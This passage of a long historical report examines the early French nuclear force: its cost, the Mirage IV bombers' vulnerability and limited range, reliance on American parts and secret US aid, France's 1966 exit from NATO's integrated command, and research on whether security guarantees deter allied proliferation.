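| Messmer's ceiling for 1970, at the 1969 level of defence spending | 25% | About 1.1% |
| Chemins de mémoire for the 1960s, if it means all military spending | 50% | Over 2% |

The force probably cost France around 1% of its national income a year by the end of the 1960s, and perhaps somewhat more. The CIA considered this cost high but "probably not too great for the French economy" if growth continued and inflation stayed under control. The Algerian war had ended in 1962, and defence as a whole was taking a smaller share of national product each year, down to 4.23% in 1969, so nuclear weapons took up a growing part of the defence budget.

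France cut the rest of its armed forces to fund this. The historian Frédéric Turpin told the colloquium that the first two programme laws, which covered 1960 to 1969, overran their budgets by more than 50%. The government cut the number of troops three times, and the army, which had always had priority, gave up equipment to fund the bomb. The money was still not enough, and by 1969 the nuclear programme was running more than six months late on average.

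Officials had expected much of this. Two weeks after the first test, an analyst at the French Foreign Ministry (1960) warned Couve de Murville that a few dozen bombs on short-range, vulnerable Mirages would cost hundreds of billions of francs. The analyst estimated that missiles that could threaten Moscow would take another eight to ten years and 500 billion more francs. That schedule was slightly optimistic. Matching the thermonuclear forces of the great powers might cost several trillion, and those powers could well move further ahead in the meantime. These were almost certainly old francs, in which case 500 billion was about a billion dollars.

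### Ten years without an assured reply

From its start in 1964 until the early 1970s, the French force was vulnerable to the kind of surprise attack Wohlstetter had warned about. It consisted only of aircraft on known airfields, and an enemy could hope to destroy most of them before they took off.

According to Pelopidas and Philippe, the French air force had nine of its thirty-six Mirages ready at any moment, one at each airfield. Nine more could follow within two hours, but the last needed eighteen hours, and Soviet missiles would have arrived within minutes. The force never came close to the plan that Air & Space Forces Magazine described in 1964, which was to keep twelve Mirages in the air at all times and twelve more ready to leave within four minutes.

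A top-secret 1972 report by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which Pelopidas and Philippe found in the archives, noted that France had no system to warn it of incoming missiles. The committee thought a Soviet first strike would very probably destroy all eighteen of France's missile silos. It rated the French bombers' chances of survival as "very poor", even if a political crisis gave the French time to spread them over more airfields.

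A submarine on patrol can survive such a strike because the attacker does not know where it is. But a single submarine spends part of its time in port, and France needed three before it could expect to keep one at sea continuously. For this reason Pelopidas and Philippe do not accept that France had a credible deterrent before 1974, ten years after it put its first bombers on alert. Based on some documents, they suspect that even 1974 is too early.

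### Could the bombers reach Moscow?

Pelopidas, a political scientist, and Philippe, a former safety engineer for French nuclear weapons, also question whether the bombers could have reached their main target. The shortest usable route from the base at Cambrai to Moscow ran north past Denmark and over Finland, a distance of about 1,650 miles. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. Refuelling in the air added about 300 miles to the aircraft's range, which left 1,350 miles to fly on full tanks.
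2. The tanks held about 15,000 litres.
3. Flying half the distance at supersonic speed, the aircraft burned about 17.5 litres a mile.
4. 15,000 divided by 17.5 is about 860 miles, nearly 500 short.

Even at subsonic speed and high altitude, using an estimated 12 litres a mile, the aircraft could cover only 1,250 miles, still 100 miles short. British intelligence put its range at 1,200 miles. A year after the bombers entered service, better Soviet anti-aircraft missiles forced the French to plan low-altitude flights, which halved the range.

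French planners had been more hopeful. An air force map of 1961 showed Moscow within reach of a one-way flight by the northern route. In 1964 the official radius was 1,000 miles, or about 2,000 miles one way. These figures cannot all be right, and estimates of range depend heavily on the assumed speed and height. But Moscow was at best near the limit of a one-way flight that depended on finding a tanker. Other Soviet cities, such as Riga and Kaliningrad, were much closer.

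During a drill at the Orange air base, a faulty display led one crew to believe that their mission was real, and they took off with a nuclear bomb. As instructed, they ignored repeated attempts to recall them. They turned back only because there was no tanker at the meeting point. De Gaulle's staff never told him about the incident.

### Bought first, explained later

*Unfit for purpose* makes the larger claim that the early force was not based on any strategy. The government ordered the Mirage IV prototype in April 1957, before anyone had worked out what it was for. In November 1961, with fifty bombers on order, the chief of the general staff, André Puget, told the prime minister that no service chief had made "operational studies of any value" about which weapons France needed.

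The only calculation of how many bombers France needed, in a classified air force note of April 1959, assumed a joint attack with the United States and Britain on twenty Soviet cities. If France was responsible for two of them, about 40 bombers would be enough. To attack alone, it would need at least 316 to get through Soviet air defences, which the note dismissed as unrealistic. France built 40 bombs and 36 front-line bombers, so its independent force was sized for an attack alongside allies.

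Pelopidas and Philippe add that the bombs were too weak. In 1962 and early 1963 de Gaulle told his minister Alain Peyrefitte that France must be able to kill as many Russians as there were French people, or a quarter or half of the Russian population. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that one French bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a large Soviet city. At the higher figure, 40 bombs that all reached their targets would have killed about five million people, against the 30 to 60 million de Gaulle had in mind. This objection is weaker than the others, because de Gaulle was talking loosely and proportional deterrence never required losses on that scale, as Gallois's Hungarian example shows.

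Some of the people responsible for the force had doubts about it. Francis Perrin of the CEA warned de Gaulle in July 1959 that a few bombs would create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". Puget thought the Mirages had no deterrent value if France acted alone but would be useful in bargaining with its allies. Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote in May 1962 that the force was mostly meant to trigger the American one without consulting the Americans.

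De Gaulle held a similar view. In a note of May 1963 he wrote that France would fire at Russia as soon as it was attacked, and that this might also bring in the Americans, who had "the only really effective means of defense" for the continent. He told Peyrefitte that the force was "the starter". Pelopidas and Philippe call this a catalytic posture, in which a weak state uses its weapons to draw in a strong one. Beaufre made much the same case in public and considered the posture a strength. But it meant that France controlled when to fire while still relying on Washington for much of the effect.

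### The defence from uncertainty

Gallois answered all these technical complaints by arguing that the French force would deter any attacker who was not certain it would fail, because the loss of even one great city would outweigh anything the attacker could gain in France. On this view, Soviet planners could not ignore nine bombers on alert, even though most would probably be destroyed on the ground or run out of fuel.

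Pelopidas and Philippe reply that Gallois himself insisted that the force must survive a first strike, and the Mirages probably would not have survived one. They also cite a 1963 CIA summary in which a well-placed French source privately called the Mirage force obsolete. The historian Claude Carlier has identified the source as Gallois, who had helped to specify the aircraft and sold aircraft for its maker, Dassault. De Gaulle believed that Gallois had denied saying it. The opinion was not unusual. Marey (1960) had already written in a military weekly, in *La nouvelle loi-programme définit la politique militaire de la France*, that the Mirage IV would no doubt be out of date as a strategic bomber by 1966.

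A more serious problem with the defence is that it undermines the best argument for building the Mirages. If the smallest chance of French retaliation was enough to deter an attack, the smallest chance of American retaliation should have been enough too, and the American arsenal was far larger and much harder to destroy. De Gaulle doubted that Washington would act, but he never claimed to be certain that it would not.

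Knowing what Soviet leaders believed would settle much of this, but there is little evidence. Pelopidas and Philippe cite a March 1964 report from the Soviet embassy in Paris, which repeated the view that the French contribution could not play a significant role for some years. They find no sign that the Mirages influenced Soviet work on interceptor aircraft. They also retell a story in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, invited President Pompidou to turn a launch key in 1970 and then told him that he had just destroyed France. This evidence is limited because the Soviet government was secretive, and it may have mocked a small force that it still preferred not to test. Western opinion of the force changed over time. In 1962 Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called the planned French force a danger to everyone. In 1988 he judged that it had been comparable to Britain's by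 1969, which he called remarkable.

The comparison overstated France's relative strength. By 1969 Britain had bombers, missile submarines on patrol and far more warheads than France, which had only its Mirages and about 40 bombs.

### American parts in a French force

The bomber's range was short partly because France had earlier tried to avoid depending on America. In early 1959 Dassault was developing a Mirage twice the size of the prototype, and it would have needed either four engines or two larger ones from the United States. In August the armed forces minister, Pierre Guillaumat, cancelled it because of the cost, the technical risks and the possibility that it would need American engines. The smaller aircraft he chose instead could use French engines but could not fly far enough without refuelling.

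Air force officers first thought of having Mirages refuel each other. In January 1961 they told their attachés in London and Washington to look for second-hand or second-best tankers, since crews would need them only once, when France had no choice but to use "the weapon of despair". Messmer asked McNamara for help in July 1962, a month after McNamara had attacked independent nuclear forces at Ann Arbor. The United States still sold France twelve Boeing KC-135s.

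Other parts came from abroad. A British company supplied the radar that measured the bomber's speed and drift, and an American company supplied its long-range radio. The strips it would drop to confuse Soviet radar were British, and an American military grant paid for its jamming equipment. French companies made the guidance units of the Albion missiles but relied on American patents and know-how. The units could aim the missiles only within 60 degrees either side of a fixed direction, towards the Soviet Union, although de Gaulle said French weapons should be able to defend France against an attack from anywhere.

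None of this gave Washington a supplier veto, meaning the power to stop France from using what it had bought. France could fly its tankers without an American code. The United States could refuse to supply spare parts or new aircraft, which would have weakened the force over months or years. This was a much looser dependence than relying on American warheads under American guard.

France also relied at first on American uranium to develop its submarine reactor. Its first submarine design used natural uranium, which France could supply itself, but the project failed in 1959. It then built a prototype reactor on land at Cadarache, in the south, to run on enriched uranium. The enrichment plant at Pierrelatte was years from completion, so the United States sold France the fuel under an agreement of May 1959, on condition that France use it only on land. The prototype started up in August 1964,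 and the submarines later ran on uranium from Pierrelatte. This is perhaps the best example of a state using a supplier to end its dependence on that supplier, because American fuel let French engineers learn to build a reactor several years before France could enrich the uranium for one.

### The 1964 directive and the computers

American policy hardened as the French force came closer to service. On 20 April 1964, under President Johnson, Bundy signed National Security Action Memorandum 294, which barred government departments from helping France with nuclear warheads or delivery systems. The ban covered equipment sales and exchanges between companies as well as official help. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a guide to declassified American documents, describes the memorandum as formalizing a policy that had been developing since the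 last Eisenhower years.

This policy covered large computers, which weapons designers needed to calculate how a warhead would behave. The fastest machines of the mid-1960s were American, and when the CEA's weapons laboratories tried to buy the largest, such as the Control Data 6600, the American government refused the export licences. General Electric, an American company, had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964.

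De Gaulle's government answered in 1966 with Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a French computer industry. It merged several small firms into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and supported it with subsidies and public orders. It also founded a research institute, now called Inria. The first large computer CII sold was an American design made under licence. CII later developed its own machines, and in 1973 it formed a partnership with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands. Two years later the French government abandoned the partnership and the plan, and merged CII into a company partly owned by the American firm Honeywell.

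Plan Calcul failed as an attempt to escape American export controls. France tested its thermonuclear device in August 1968, less than two years after CII was founded, so the company can't have contributed much to it. In 1970 French officials were still asking Washington for more powerful computers to make "more reliable and effective nuclear weapons". In August 1975, the year the plan ended, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the French president that Congress would make trouble over any such export. Supplying the weapons laboratories had been the most urgent reason for the plan, but it also had commercial aims, trained engineers and left France with some industry.

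The American refusal did not achieve its purpose either, because France got its thermonuclear bomb. It probably made the work slower and more expensive.

### Secret American help

In late 1969, with de Gaulle out of office and Richard Nixon in the White House, the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with France's missiles. Nixon made the basic decision to help after meeting Pompidou in February 1970. Both governments kept the arrangement secret, and it became public only in 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman described it, drawing on interviews with more than 100 former officials. Documents the American government has since released largely confirm his account.

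The help grew in stages:

- March 1971: Nixon approved what Kissinger, then his national security adviser, called "minimal aid". American experts could help make existing French missiles more reliable but could not help design new ones.
- June 1972: talks on nuclear safety began. The Americans could explain the principles of the coded locks on their weapons, but not the details.
- March 1973: Nixon added information on protecting missiles and warheads against nuclear explosions, on simulating such explosions, and on Soviet missile defences.
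- June 1975: President Ford approved further help with protecting missiles and with putting several warheads on one missile, as long as they could not strike separate targets. He ruled out the use of the American test site in Nevada.

American help with missiles worked by correspondence and visits. French engineers sent summaries of their technical problems, on anything from propulsion to electrical connectors. The Americans replied with advice, and the two sides met to discuss it. The French said this saved them "time and money".

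Help with warheads was more delicate, because the Atomic Energy Act forbade sharing design information. In August 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked Kissinger for "negative guidance" on the trigger of a new warhead. French designers would describe what they were doing, and the Americans would tell them when they were going wrong. Kissinger thought this did not need Congress's consent. Ullman's sources said the Americans did give such guidance. The released documents show that the French asked for it and that White House staff were still holding back in 1975, so the guidance may have come later, perhaps under President Carter.

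Nixon and Kissinger thought a better French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. Kissinger also wanted influence over French policy. According to the Wilson Center, he hoped to use French rivalry with Britain to keep Western Europe from uniting "as a bloc against us". He planned to make Galley "drool" while giving him very little for the time being. He asked for nothing formal in return, because the "real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy".

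During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, France and other European governments opposed American policy in the Middle East. An American envoy then told Galley, in effect, that French conduct was removing the political basis for the earlier understandings. Work already under way continued, but Galley's new requests made no progress for more than a year. Pompidou and his foreign minister complained bitterly that the Americans were breaking their word.

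This was the kind of pressure that de Gaulle had wanted to avoid, but its effect was limited. The United States could slow the next generation of French missiles but could not disable those already in the silos and submarines, and France went on opposing American policy. American help had not created the force, since France had tested its bombs and built its first missiles before Nixon approved any aid. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, called the French programme the "worst nuclear program in the world", while Ullman's sources thought it highly sophisticated. Either way, French engineers could have finished the work without American advice, though later and at greater cost.

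### What France still buys abroad

France now depends on other countries for less of its nuclear force than it did in 1964, and much less than Britain does, whose submarines carry American missiles. French companies build the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry France's nuclear weapons. Warheads and missiles take about a quarter of the military equipment budget in 2026, or nearly a third including the submarines, aircraft and other support they need, according to *Les paramètres industriels d'une dissuasion nucléaire élargie* (de Cordoue, 2026), written for the Institut Jacques Delors, a Paris think tank.

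De Cordoue lists several remaining dependencies. The tankers that refuel the bombers are versions of the Airbus A330 from an assembly line in Spain. The aircraft carrier, from which France can also launch nuclear-armed aircraft, uses American catapults. Some electronic components and raw materials also come from abroad. He maintains that none of this limits France's freedom to use its weapons.

He is almost certainly right about immediate use. A submarine at sea does not need a catapult or a tanker, and its missiles are French. His claim is less certain when it comes to maintaining the force. If an American government stopped supporting the catapults, the carrier would eventually be unable to launch its aircraft, and France would have to rely on its submarines and land-based bombers. Replacing foreign electronics could take even longer, and nobody outside the programme knows how many of those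 components have a French substitute.

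## What did France give up and keep when it left NATO's integrated command?

De Gaulle took back the forces on which NATO had a claim, the French fleet and the French troops in West Germany, in stages between 1959 and 1966. He then ordered the allied headquarters and American bases out of France. He kept France in the treaty throughout, and NATO never commanded the French nuclear force.

### The navy first

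In March 1959, six months after his memorandum to Eisenhower and Macmillan, de Gaulle withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. He explained at a press conference that NATO did not cover the Middle East or Africa, where France might have to act on its own. "But how could she do so if her fleet were not available?" he asked. Goodman sees the withdrawal as the first step in carrying out the memorandum's threat to put France's worldwide interests ahead of its part in NATO. But his stated reason was also real, since France was then fighting a war in Algeria, across the Mediterranean.

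That November he told officers at the French staff college that integration dated from a time when France had not yet recovered and the danger seemed "imminent and unbounded". He said such systems "have had their day". In 1963, according to Vaïsse, France withdrew its naval forces in the North Atlantic as well. In April 1964 the French government announced that its officers would leave the staff of NATO's Atlantic command. French admirals still had working arrangements with the allied commanders.

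### What American intelligence expected

Hughes (1965), in *Can We Do Business With De Gaulle?*, summarised two papers that his State Department intelligence bureau had written in December 1964. In one, analysts predicted that de Gaulle would leave his remaining NATO commitments sooner if West Germany joined a shared nuclear fleet, because he would then stop hoping for German support for his plans for Europe. In the other, they judged that he ran little political risk at home. Hughes himself expected de Gaulle to act at once if the allies created the fleet, and "by 1969 in any case". He also thought de Gaulle would probably tell NATO's supreme headquarters, SHAPE, to leave France.

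The forecast was good, although the allies never created the fleet. De Gaulle acted anyway, three years before the latest date Hughes had given. In May 1964, analysts in the bureau had also written that de Gaulle did not want to wreck the alliance. They thought he wanted to create "situations of fact" in which France still took part in the alliance's military affairs, but outside the integrated commands.

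Hughes considered whether de Gaulle might stop France's withdrawals in return for regular three-power talks, which the Americans could present to the other allies as preparation for United Nations Security Council meetings. He put the chance of agreement at "a good deal less than even" and warned that the United States might have to concede too much.

### The letter and the deadlines

In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, dated 7 March 1966, de Gaulle wrote that France would remain in the treaty after 1969, when members could first leave, unless East-West relations changed fundamentally. France would still fight beside any ally that was attacked without provocation. But it meant to recover "the entire exercise of her sovereignty over her territory", which he said was impaired by foreign troops and allied use of French airspace. It would leave the integrated commands and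 stop placing forces at NATO's disposal.

His government gave fuller reasons that week in a memorandum to the other fourteen members, printed in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO*. It argued that the Soviet threat was no longer immediate, that Western Europe had recovered economically, and that France was acquiring atomic weapons, which by their nature it could not integrate. It added that a nuclear balance had replaced the American monopoly and that the centre of international crises had moved to Asia. The last point alluded to Vietnam, where the United States was fighting. According to Vaïsse, de Gaulle feared that integration might draw France into such a war.

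Only the remark about the nuclear balance relates to de Gaulle's doubt that Washington would risk New York for Paris. The claim that the threat had faded even makes that doubt less important, since a country in less danger has less need of either an American guarantee or a French bomb. The reduced threat did make it safer for France to leave at that time.

The French government set these dates in a further note on 29 March:

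- 1 July 1966: French forces in West Germany would leave NATO command, and French staff would leave the integrated headquarters.
- 23 July 1966: French staff would leave the NATO Defense College.
- 1 April 1967: the allied military headquarters and the American and Canadian forces would be out of France. EBSCO puts these forces at 26,000 people.

The American government objected on 12 April that France had never tried to negotiate (CVCE, *Response from the U.S. Government to the Aide-mémoire of the French Government*, 2012). Article 12 of the treaty let any member ask for a review after ten years, and Washington had repeatedly invited French proposals. The French had already answered that talks would fail because their allies wanted either no change or more integration. They were probably right, since the other fourteen members had declared the integrated organisation essential on 18 March.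 But de Gaulle had made little effort to find out. Goodman reports that he twice promised Eisenhower a detailed plan for reforming the alliance and never sent one.

The American legal case was stronger on the bases. France had signed agreements on air bases, a supply depot, a headquarters and a pipeline, and these agreements were to last as long as the treaty unless both governments agreed to end them. The Americans offered to apply the terms of a later agreement on communications, which allowed a year of talks followed by a year's notice. That would have given them about two years to leave, instead of the one year de Gaulle had allowed.

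Johnson did not insist on the second year. On 14 March 1967, General Lyman Lemnitzer, both NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe and commander of American forces in Europe, presided as soldiers lowered the French and American flags at the base in Saint-Germain-en-Laye, according to CVCE's *France and NATO*.

France had asked only the military headquarters to leave, but in June 1966 the other members decided to keep NATO's political council close to SHAPE. Britain offered London, but as CVCE's *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal* explains, the allies preferred the mainland because it was nearer to a possible front, and they chose Belgium. SHAPE moved to Mons and the council to Brussels.

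Opposition in Paris was loud but did de Gaulle little harm, as State Department analysts had expected. René Pleven, a former defence minister, told the National Assembly on 14 April that the withdrawal endangered Europe. François Mitterrand called it "voluntary isolation" and six days later voted for a motion to bring down the government. The motion failed. When Mitterrand became president in 1981, he left the policy in place.

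### Johnson's decision not to retaliate

According to the Sun Journal, Johnson's advisers Ball, former secretary of state Dean Acheson and the diplomat John McCloy thought the United States should punish France by withdrawing its guarantee. Johnson refused to quarrel in public and ordered a quick departure. He told McNamara that when a man asks you to leave his house, "you get your hat and go".

In his first short reply, Johnson told de Gaulle that the decision raised grave questions about the relationship between the alliance's "responsibilities and benefits". On 22 March he wrote that the complaint about sovereignty puzzled him, because the troops had come at France's invitation. Rusk, his secretary of state, recalled in Prospect's *The way we were* that Johnson made him ask de Gaulle whether the American war cemeteries should leave too. By Rusk's account, de Gaulle was embarrassed and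 had nothing to say.

By showing restraint, Johnson kept France's return possible, and he told de Gaulle that France's place would be waiting. He also avoided making a threat that he could hardly have carried out while American troops stayed in West Germany.

### American warheads for French forces in Germany

Johnson's government did take away one thing, which was French access to American nuclear warheads. In 1959 de Gaulle had refused to allow American nuclear bombs on French soil unless France controlled them, but from the early 1960s French units in West Germany trained to fire American warheads that American soldiers guarded.

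The two governments' agreement of 6 September 1960 covered a NATO stockpile in Germany for French forces assigned to the alliance. An annual history by the headquarters of the US Army in Europe, transcribed in USArmyGermany's *576th US Army Artillery Group*, lists 100 warheads at six sites. Those at Saarlouis, Trier, Villingen and Radolfzell were for Honest John, an artillery rocket with a range of about fifty kilometres. Those at Böttingen and Inneringen were for Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile. *French Army Air Defense Missiles* (Dessornes, 2007), which draws heavily on veterans' accounts, reports that French F-100 fighter-bombers at Bremgarten also had American nuclear bombs.

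Dessornes describes how control worked at the Nike sites, the first of which received nuclear warheads in March 1964:

1. French crews manned the radars and launchers. An American detachment of about 150 men lived on each site and looked after the warheads.
2. An order to fire came down NATO's chain of command, from SACEUR to the battery.
3. The American government sent its own release in coded messages.
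4. Only then could the Americans insert the plugs that armed the warhead.

This was a dual-key arrangement, but it gave France less control than Britain had over Thor. A Thor launch needed an order from the British government. According to Dessornes, a Nike launch needed orders from NATO and from Washington, so Paris could stop it only by telling the French crews to disobey or by taking them out of NATO. West Germany had even less say, although any explosion would probably have been above its territory.

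French commanders seem to have doubted that permission to use nuclear weapons would ever come. Dessornes writes that they gave the first Nike unit extra modern infantry weapons in case Soviet troops overran it before anyone authorised nuclear fire. French and American personnel at the sites still got on well, and one American soldier remembered playing in a jazz band with a French air force sergeant on piano.

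Dessornes doubts that de Gaulle would have approved such an arrangement and suspects that an earlier government had agreed to it. French governments had chosen both weapons before he returned to power, but the stockpile agreement dates from his second year as president. He probably tolerated it because the warheads were not in France and his army needed them. According to Theatrum Belli's *Le nucléaire dans l'armée de Terre*, a French military account, every large allied formation in that part of the front had Honest John rockets. French divisions without them would have been the weak point in the line.

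The agreement applied only to forces assigned to NATO. The Americans pointed out in their note of 12 April that it would therefore lapse "by its own terms" on 1 July. Officials in Washington told reporters the same thing in late May, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (1966), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

American commanders had prepared a plan called Fast Draw, under which they could either end their support but leave the warheads where they were, or remove everything at once. On 30 June the American ambassador notified the French government, and the order went out for immediate removal. The Americans began the work the next day with help from the French units and had finished "without incident" by 5 July.

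The United States cut off all French access to its nuclear warheads, and the withdrawal took five days. Despite several years of training, the French army could not keep any of them. In the same months, France was ending its own agreements with the United States over American objections. Each government could act alone because the United States physically held the warheads France wanted to use, and France held the land the United States wanted for bases.

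The French force at home was unaffected, and the Mirage IVs stayed on alert with French bombs. But the French army had no nuclear weapons for nine years. De Gaulle had already told the CEA to develop a short-range weapon, which became the Pluton missile, and the first Pluton regiment formed in 1975. Allied commanders expected to use Honest John to stop a breakthrough, whereas under French doctrine the president would use Pluton in a single large strike on enemy forces, as a last warning before attacking cities. West German governments disliked the plan because much of the strike might have hit Germany.

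### What remained after 1967

De Gaulle offered to leave France's forces in West Germany, which numbered 62,000 soldiers and airmen according to The Press' *French Forces* (1966). The troops had been there as part of NATO's defences, so in July 1966 France and its allies were deadlocked over the troops' legal status. They stayed after talks between Paris and Bonn. *Bündnisverteidigung und Deutschlandpolitik*, a study of these troops, calls them a special case among the Western forces in Germany because they answered only to French commanders.

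In August 1967 General Ailleret, by then chief of the French armed forces staff, exchanged letters with Lemnitzer on how the two sides would cooperate in a war. According to Vaïsse, French troops would act only on their government's orders and under French command. The agreement did not commit France to fight, but it gave French generals a plan in case their government chose to. CVCE adds that SACEUR was to give French forces in Germany American nuclear support in a nuclear war. If so, France had arranged to regain in wartime some of the firepower it had lost the previous July, though the Americans would still decide whether to use it.

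| | Before 1 July 1966 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty and political council | Member | Member |
| French forces in West Germany | Assigned to SACEUR | Still there, under French command |
| American warheads for those forces | 100, under American guard | None; wartime support planned from 1967 |
| Posts in the integrated headquarters | French officers present | French officers withdrawn in July 1966 |
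| Foreign bases in France | American and Canadian | None after April 1967 |
| French nuclear force | National | National |

France mainly lost influence over plans for a war that would probably have reached its territory. In 1967, once France was no longer there to block it, NATO officially adopted flexible response, a strategy de Gaulle had opposed for years. The armies between France and the Soviet Union now followed that strategy. Vaïsse concludes that de Gaulle failed to transform the alliance and that the crisis strengthened both it and American leadership. France also lost its privileged place beside the United States and Britain on the Standing Group, a three-power military committee that disappeared after the withdrawal. Goodman considers this a small loss because the three had rarely agreed on anything.

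Later French governments rebuilt some of the links. In July 1974 another agreement extended the planning from one army corps to the whole French First Army. Later in the 1970s General Guy Méry, the French chief of staff, and General Alexander Haig, then SACEUR, settled how they might coordinate if either side used tactical nuclear weapons.

### Was France a free rider?

France's critics could call it a free rider, a country enjoying a benefit that others paid for and could not deny to it. A Soviet army had to cross West Germany to reach France, and the American, British and German troops in its path could not defend West Germany without also defending France. France therefore lost little protection by leaving the command, and the advisers who wanted to withdraw the American guarantee had no practical way to do so. De Gaulle's preferences strengthen the charge, since he wanted French forces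 in reserve and not at the Iron Curtain, where a Soviet attack would hit first.

France's departure also forced its allies to move their headquarters and bases out of the country, and it lengthened their supply lines. By Dessornes's count, France provided 16 of the 130 anti-aircraft missile units that six European countries contributed to NATO's air defence. When the French units in Germany went home, the German air force and the US Army had to fill the gap quickly.

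The French could reply that they were not saving money. By the end of the 1960s the nuclear force was costing around 1% of national income a year, and in 1974 the allies recognised that it added to their deterrence. France also kept a large army. According to Theatrum Belli, the First Army and the tactical air force later had 220,000 men, 1,500 tanks and 450 aircraft, and were NATO's only reserve in central Europe. NATO's forces also needed French territory to stay connected, because they could not cross neutral Switzerland or Austria. De Gaulle could add that American bases had exposed France to wars it had not chosen, so removing them ended a danger as well as a benefit.

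This answers the charge that France did not contribute, but Johnson's complaint was about reliability. He wrote on 22 March that separate national forces, only loosely coordinated, had "proved disastrous in the past". A reserve of 220,000 men is worth less to a commander who does not know whether it will come. France kept the right to decide whether to send its forces, while its allies had promised theirs in advance and had to plan without knowing what France would do.

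The policy also worked only because other allies did not copy it. If West Germany had also left the integrated command and sent foreign troops home, only the West German army would have stood between France and a Soviet attack. Badalassi and Gloriant write that the bomb encouraged a "partially illusory" belief in France that it had fully recovered its independence. That seems fair for a land war, but less so for a missile threat against France alone, of the kind the Soviet government had made over Suez. Allied divisions in Germany could not stop a missile, so France depended on either an American promise or its own nuclear force.

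### The return of 2009

France stayed outside the integrated command for 43 years. President Nicolas Sarkozy announced in June 2008 that it would return, and it did so at NATO's sixtieth-anniversary summit the following April. Vaïsse gives three reasons for the return: the end of the Cold War had changed the alliance's purpose, French and allied forces had worked together in crises since the 1990s, and France wanted a common European defence that could only complement NATO. France could return for these reasons without deciding that de Gaulle had been wrong about American promises.

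Sarkozy returned France to the integrated command but kept its nuclear weapons out. The National Interest's *Terrifying* notes that France still refused to commit its arsenal to NATO. It also stayed out of the Nuclear Planning Group, where members discuss the alliance's nuclear policy. La Trompette's *La France annonce des exercices conjoints nucléaires avec l'Allemagne* reports that France was still outside the group in March 2026. French officers again serve under an American general, but he has no authority over French nuclear weapons.

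## When do other protected states seek their own weapons?

Many American allies have considered getting nuclear weapons, but France is one of the few that built them. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them allies or partners of the United States. By the 1970s, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Of the NATO allies, only Britain and France built a bomb.

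An American promise therefore did not stop allies from considering their own weapons, which takes little commitment, but it may have stopped some from building them. The Warsaw Pact is a weak comparison, because most Soviet allies were poorer than American ones and had much less freedom to make that choice.

### Do guarantees reduce the demand for weapons?

Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees make recipients significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons, as American policymakers had long assumed. In statistical work, "significantly" normally means that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, not that the effect is large.

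Other researchers have found a weaker effect. Lanoszka cites one analysis in which states allied with a major power were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, or even to consider them. In another, states with a nuclear protector were about as likely as others to have a weapons programme, but the protector discouraged them from taking it further. A third tested different measures of proliferation and found only a weak link with alliances.

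How researchers classify states can also change the results of these studies. A common dataset sorts states into those that did nothing, explored the option, pursued a programme or acquired weapons. Lanoszka objects that exploring and pursuing are hard to tell apart, and that researchers often rely on what leaders said afterwards. They may include Indonesia because its leaders talked about a bomb, but leave out West Germany, Italy and Japan, which worked to acquire the means of making bomb fuel and resisted outside scrutiny. A study that records West Germany as a protected state that never tried to get weapons will count it as a success for the American guarantee, although West Germany joined a nuclear weapons project with France and Italy in 1957.

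Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) offers a reason a state might refuse some kinds of protection. An outside promise of defense can reduce a threatened state's fear of being abandoned in a war, and so reduce its motive to build a bomb. But if the protector also wants to station nuclear weapons there, the state may fear entrapment, or being dragged into a war it wants to avoid. De Gaulle feared both abandonment and entrapment by the United States.

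### Treaties, warheads and soldiers

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, studied what deters an enemy rather than what satisfies an ally. They identified 23 publicly known cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a state stationed nuclear weapons abroad, and examined whether host countries were less likely to be attacked than others. Hosting the weapons made no measurable difference, but a formal alliance with a nuclear power deterred attacks far better than an ordinary alliance did. In a summary for general readers, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, they concluded that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was particularly weak.

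Lanoszka explains the result by noting that the protector has already paid to station its warheads. Their presence does not bind a president later. French forces in West Germany, for example, lost their American warheads in 1966.

Lanoszka argues that allies judge a nuclear promise mainly by the conventional forces behind it. Soldiers are harder to discount than a promise, because an attacker would have to fight them and they might hold out until reinforcements came. Allies start to seek their own nuclear weapons when they expect or suffer a large troop withdrawal that Washington has decided on alone.

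Fuhrmann and Sechser may be right that a treaty is enough to deter an enemy, and Lanoszka may also be right that it is not enough to reassure an ally. A Soviet planner had to take even a small chance of American retaliation seriously, while a West German chancellor wanted to be nearly certain that the United States would retaliate.

### Who receives a guarantee

Great powers are likely to give guarantees to countries in danger, which are also the countries most likely to want a bomb. This makes it hard to compare states that have guarantees with states that don't.

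Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries are in danger and ten are safe. Without protection, six of the endangered countries and one of the safe ones would seek a bomb. Now suppose that a guarantee halves the chance that a country seeks a bomb, and that the United States gives one to every endangered country and to nobody else. Three of the ten protected countries then seek a bomb, compared with one of the ten unprotected ones. Anyone comparing the two groups would think that guarantees triple the risk, even though they halved it for the countries that received them.

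The error can also go the other way. If Washington mostly protected governments that had already agreed not to build a bomb, few of its allies would seek one even if its promise had no effect. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, adds that proliferation can strengthen a great power's commitment. An ally that started a weapons programme and received a firmer promise in return would then count as both well protected and interested in a bomb.

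Researchers can reduce these errors by comparing countries that face similar threats. But the decision to seek weapons depends on how frightened a government is and how much help it expects, and both are very hard to measure.

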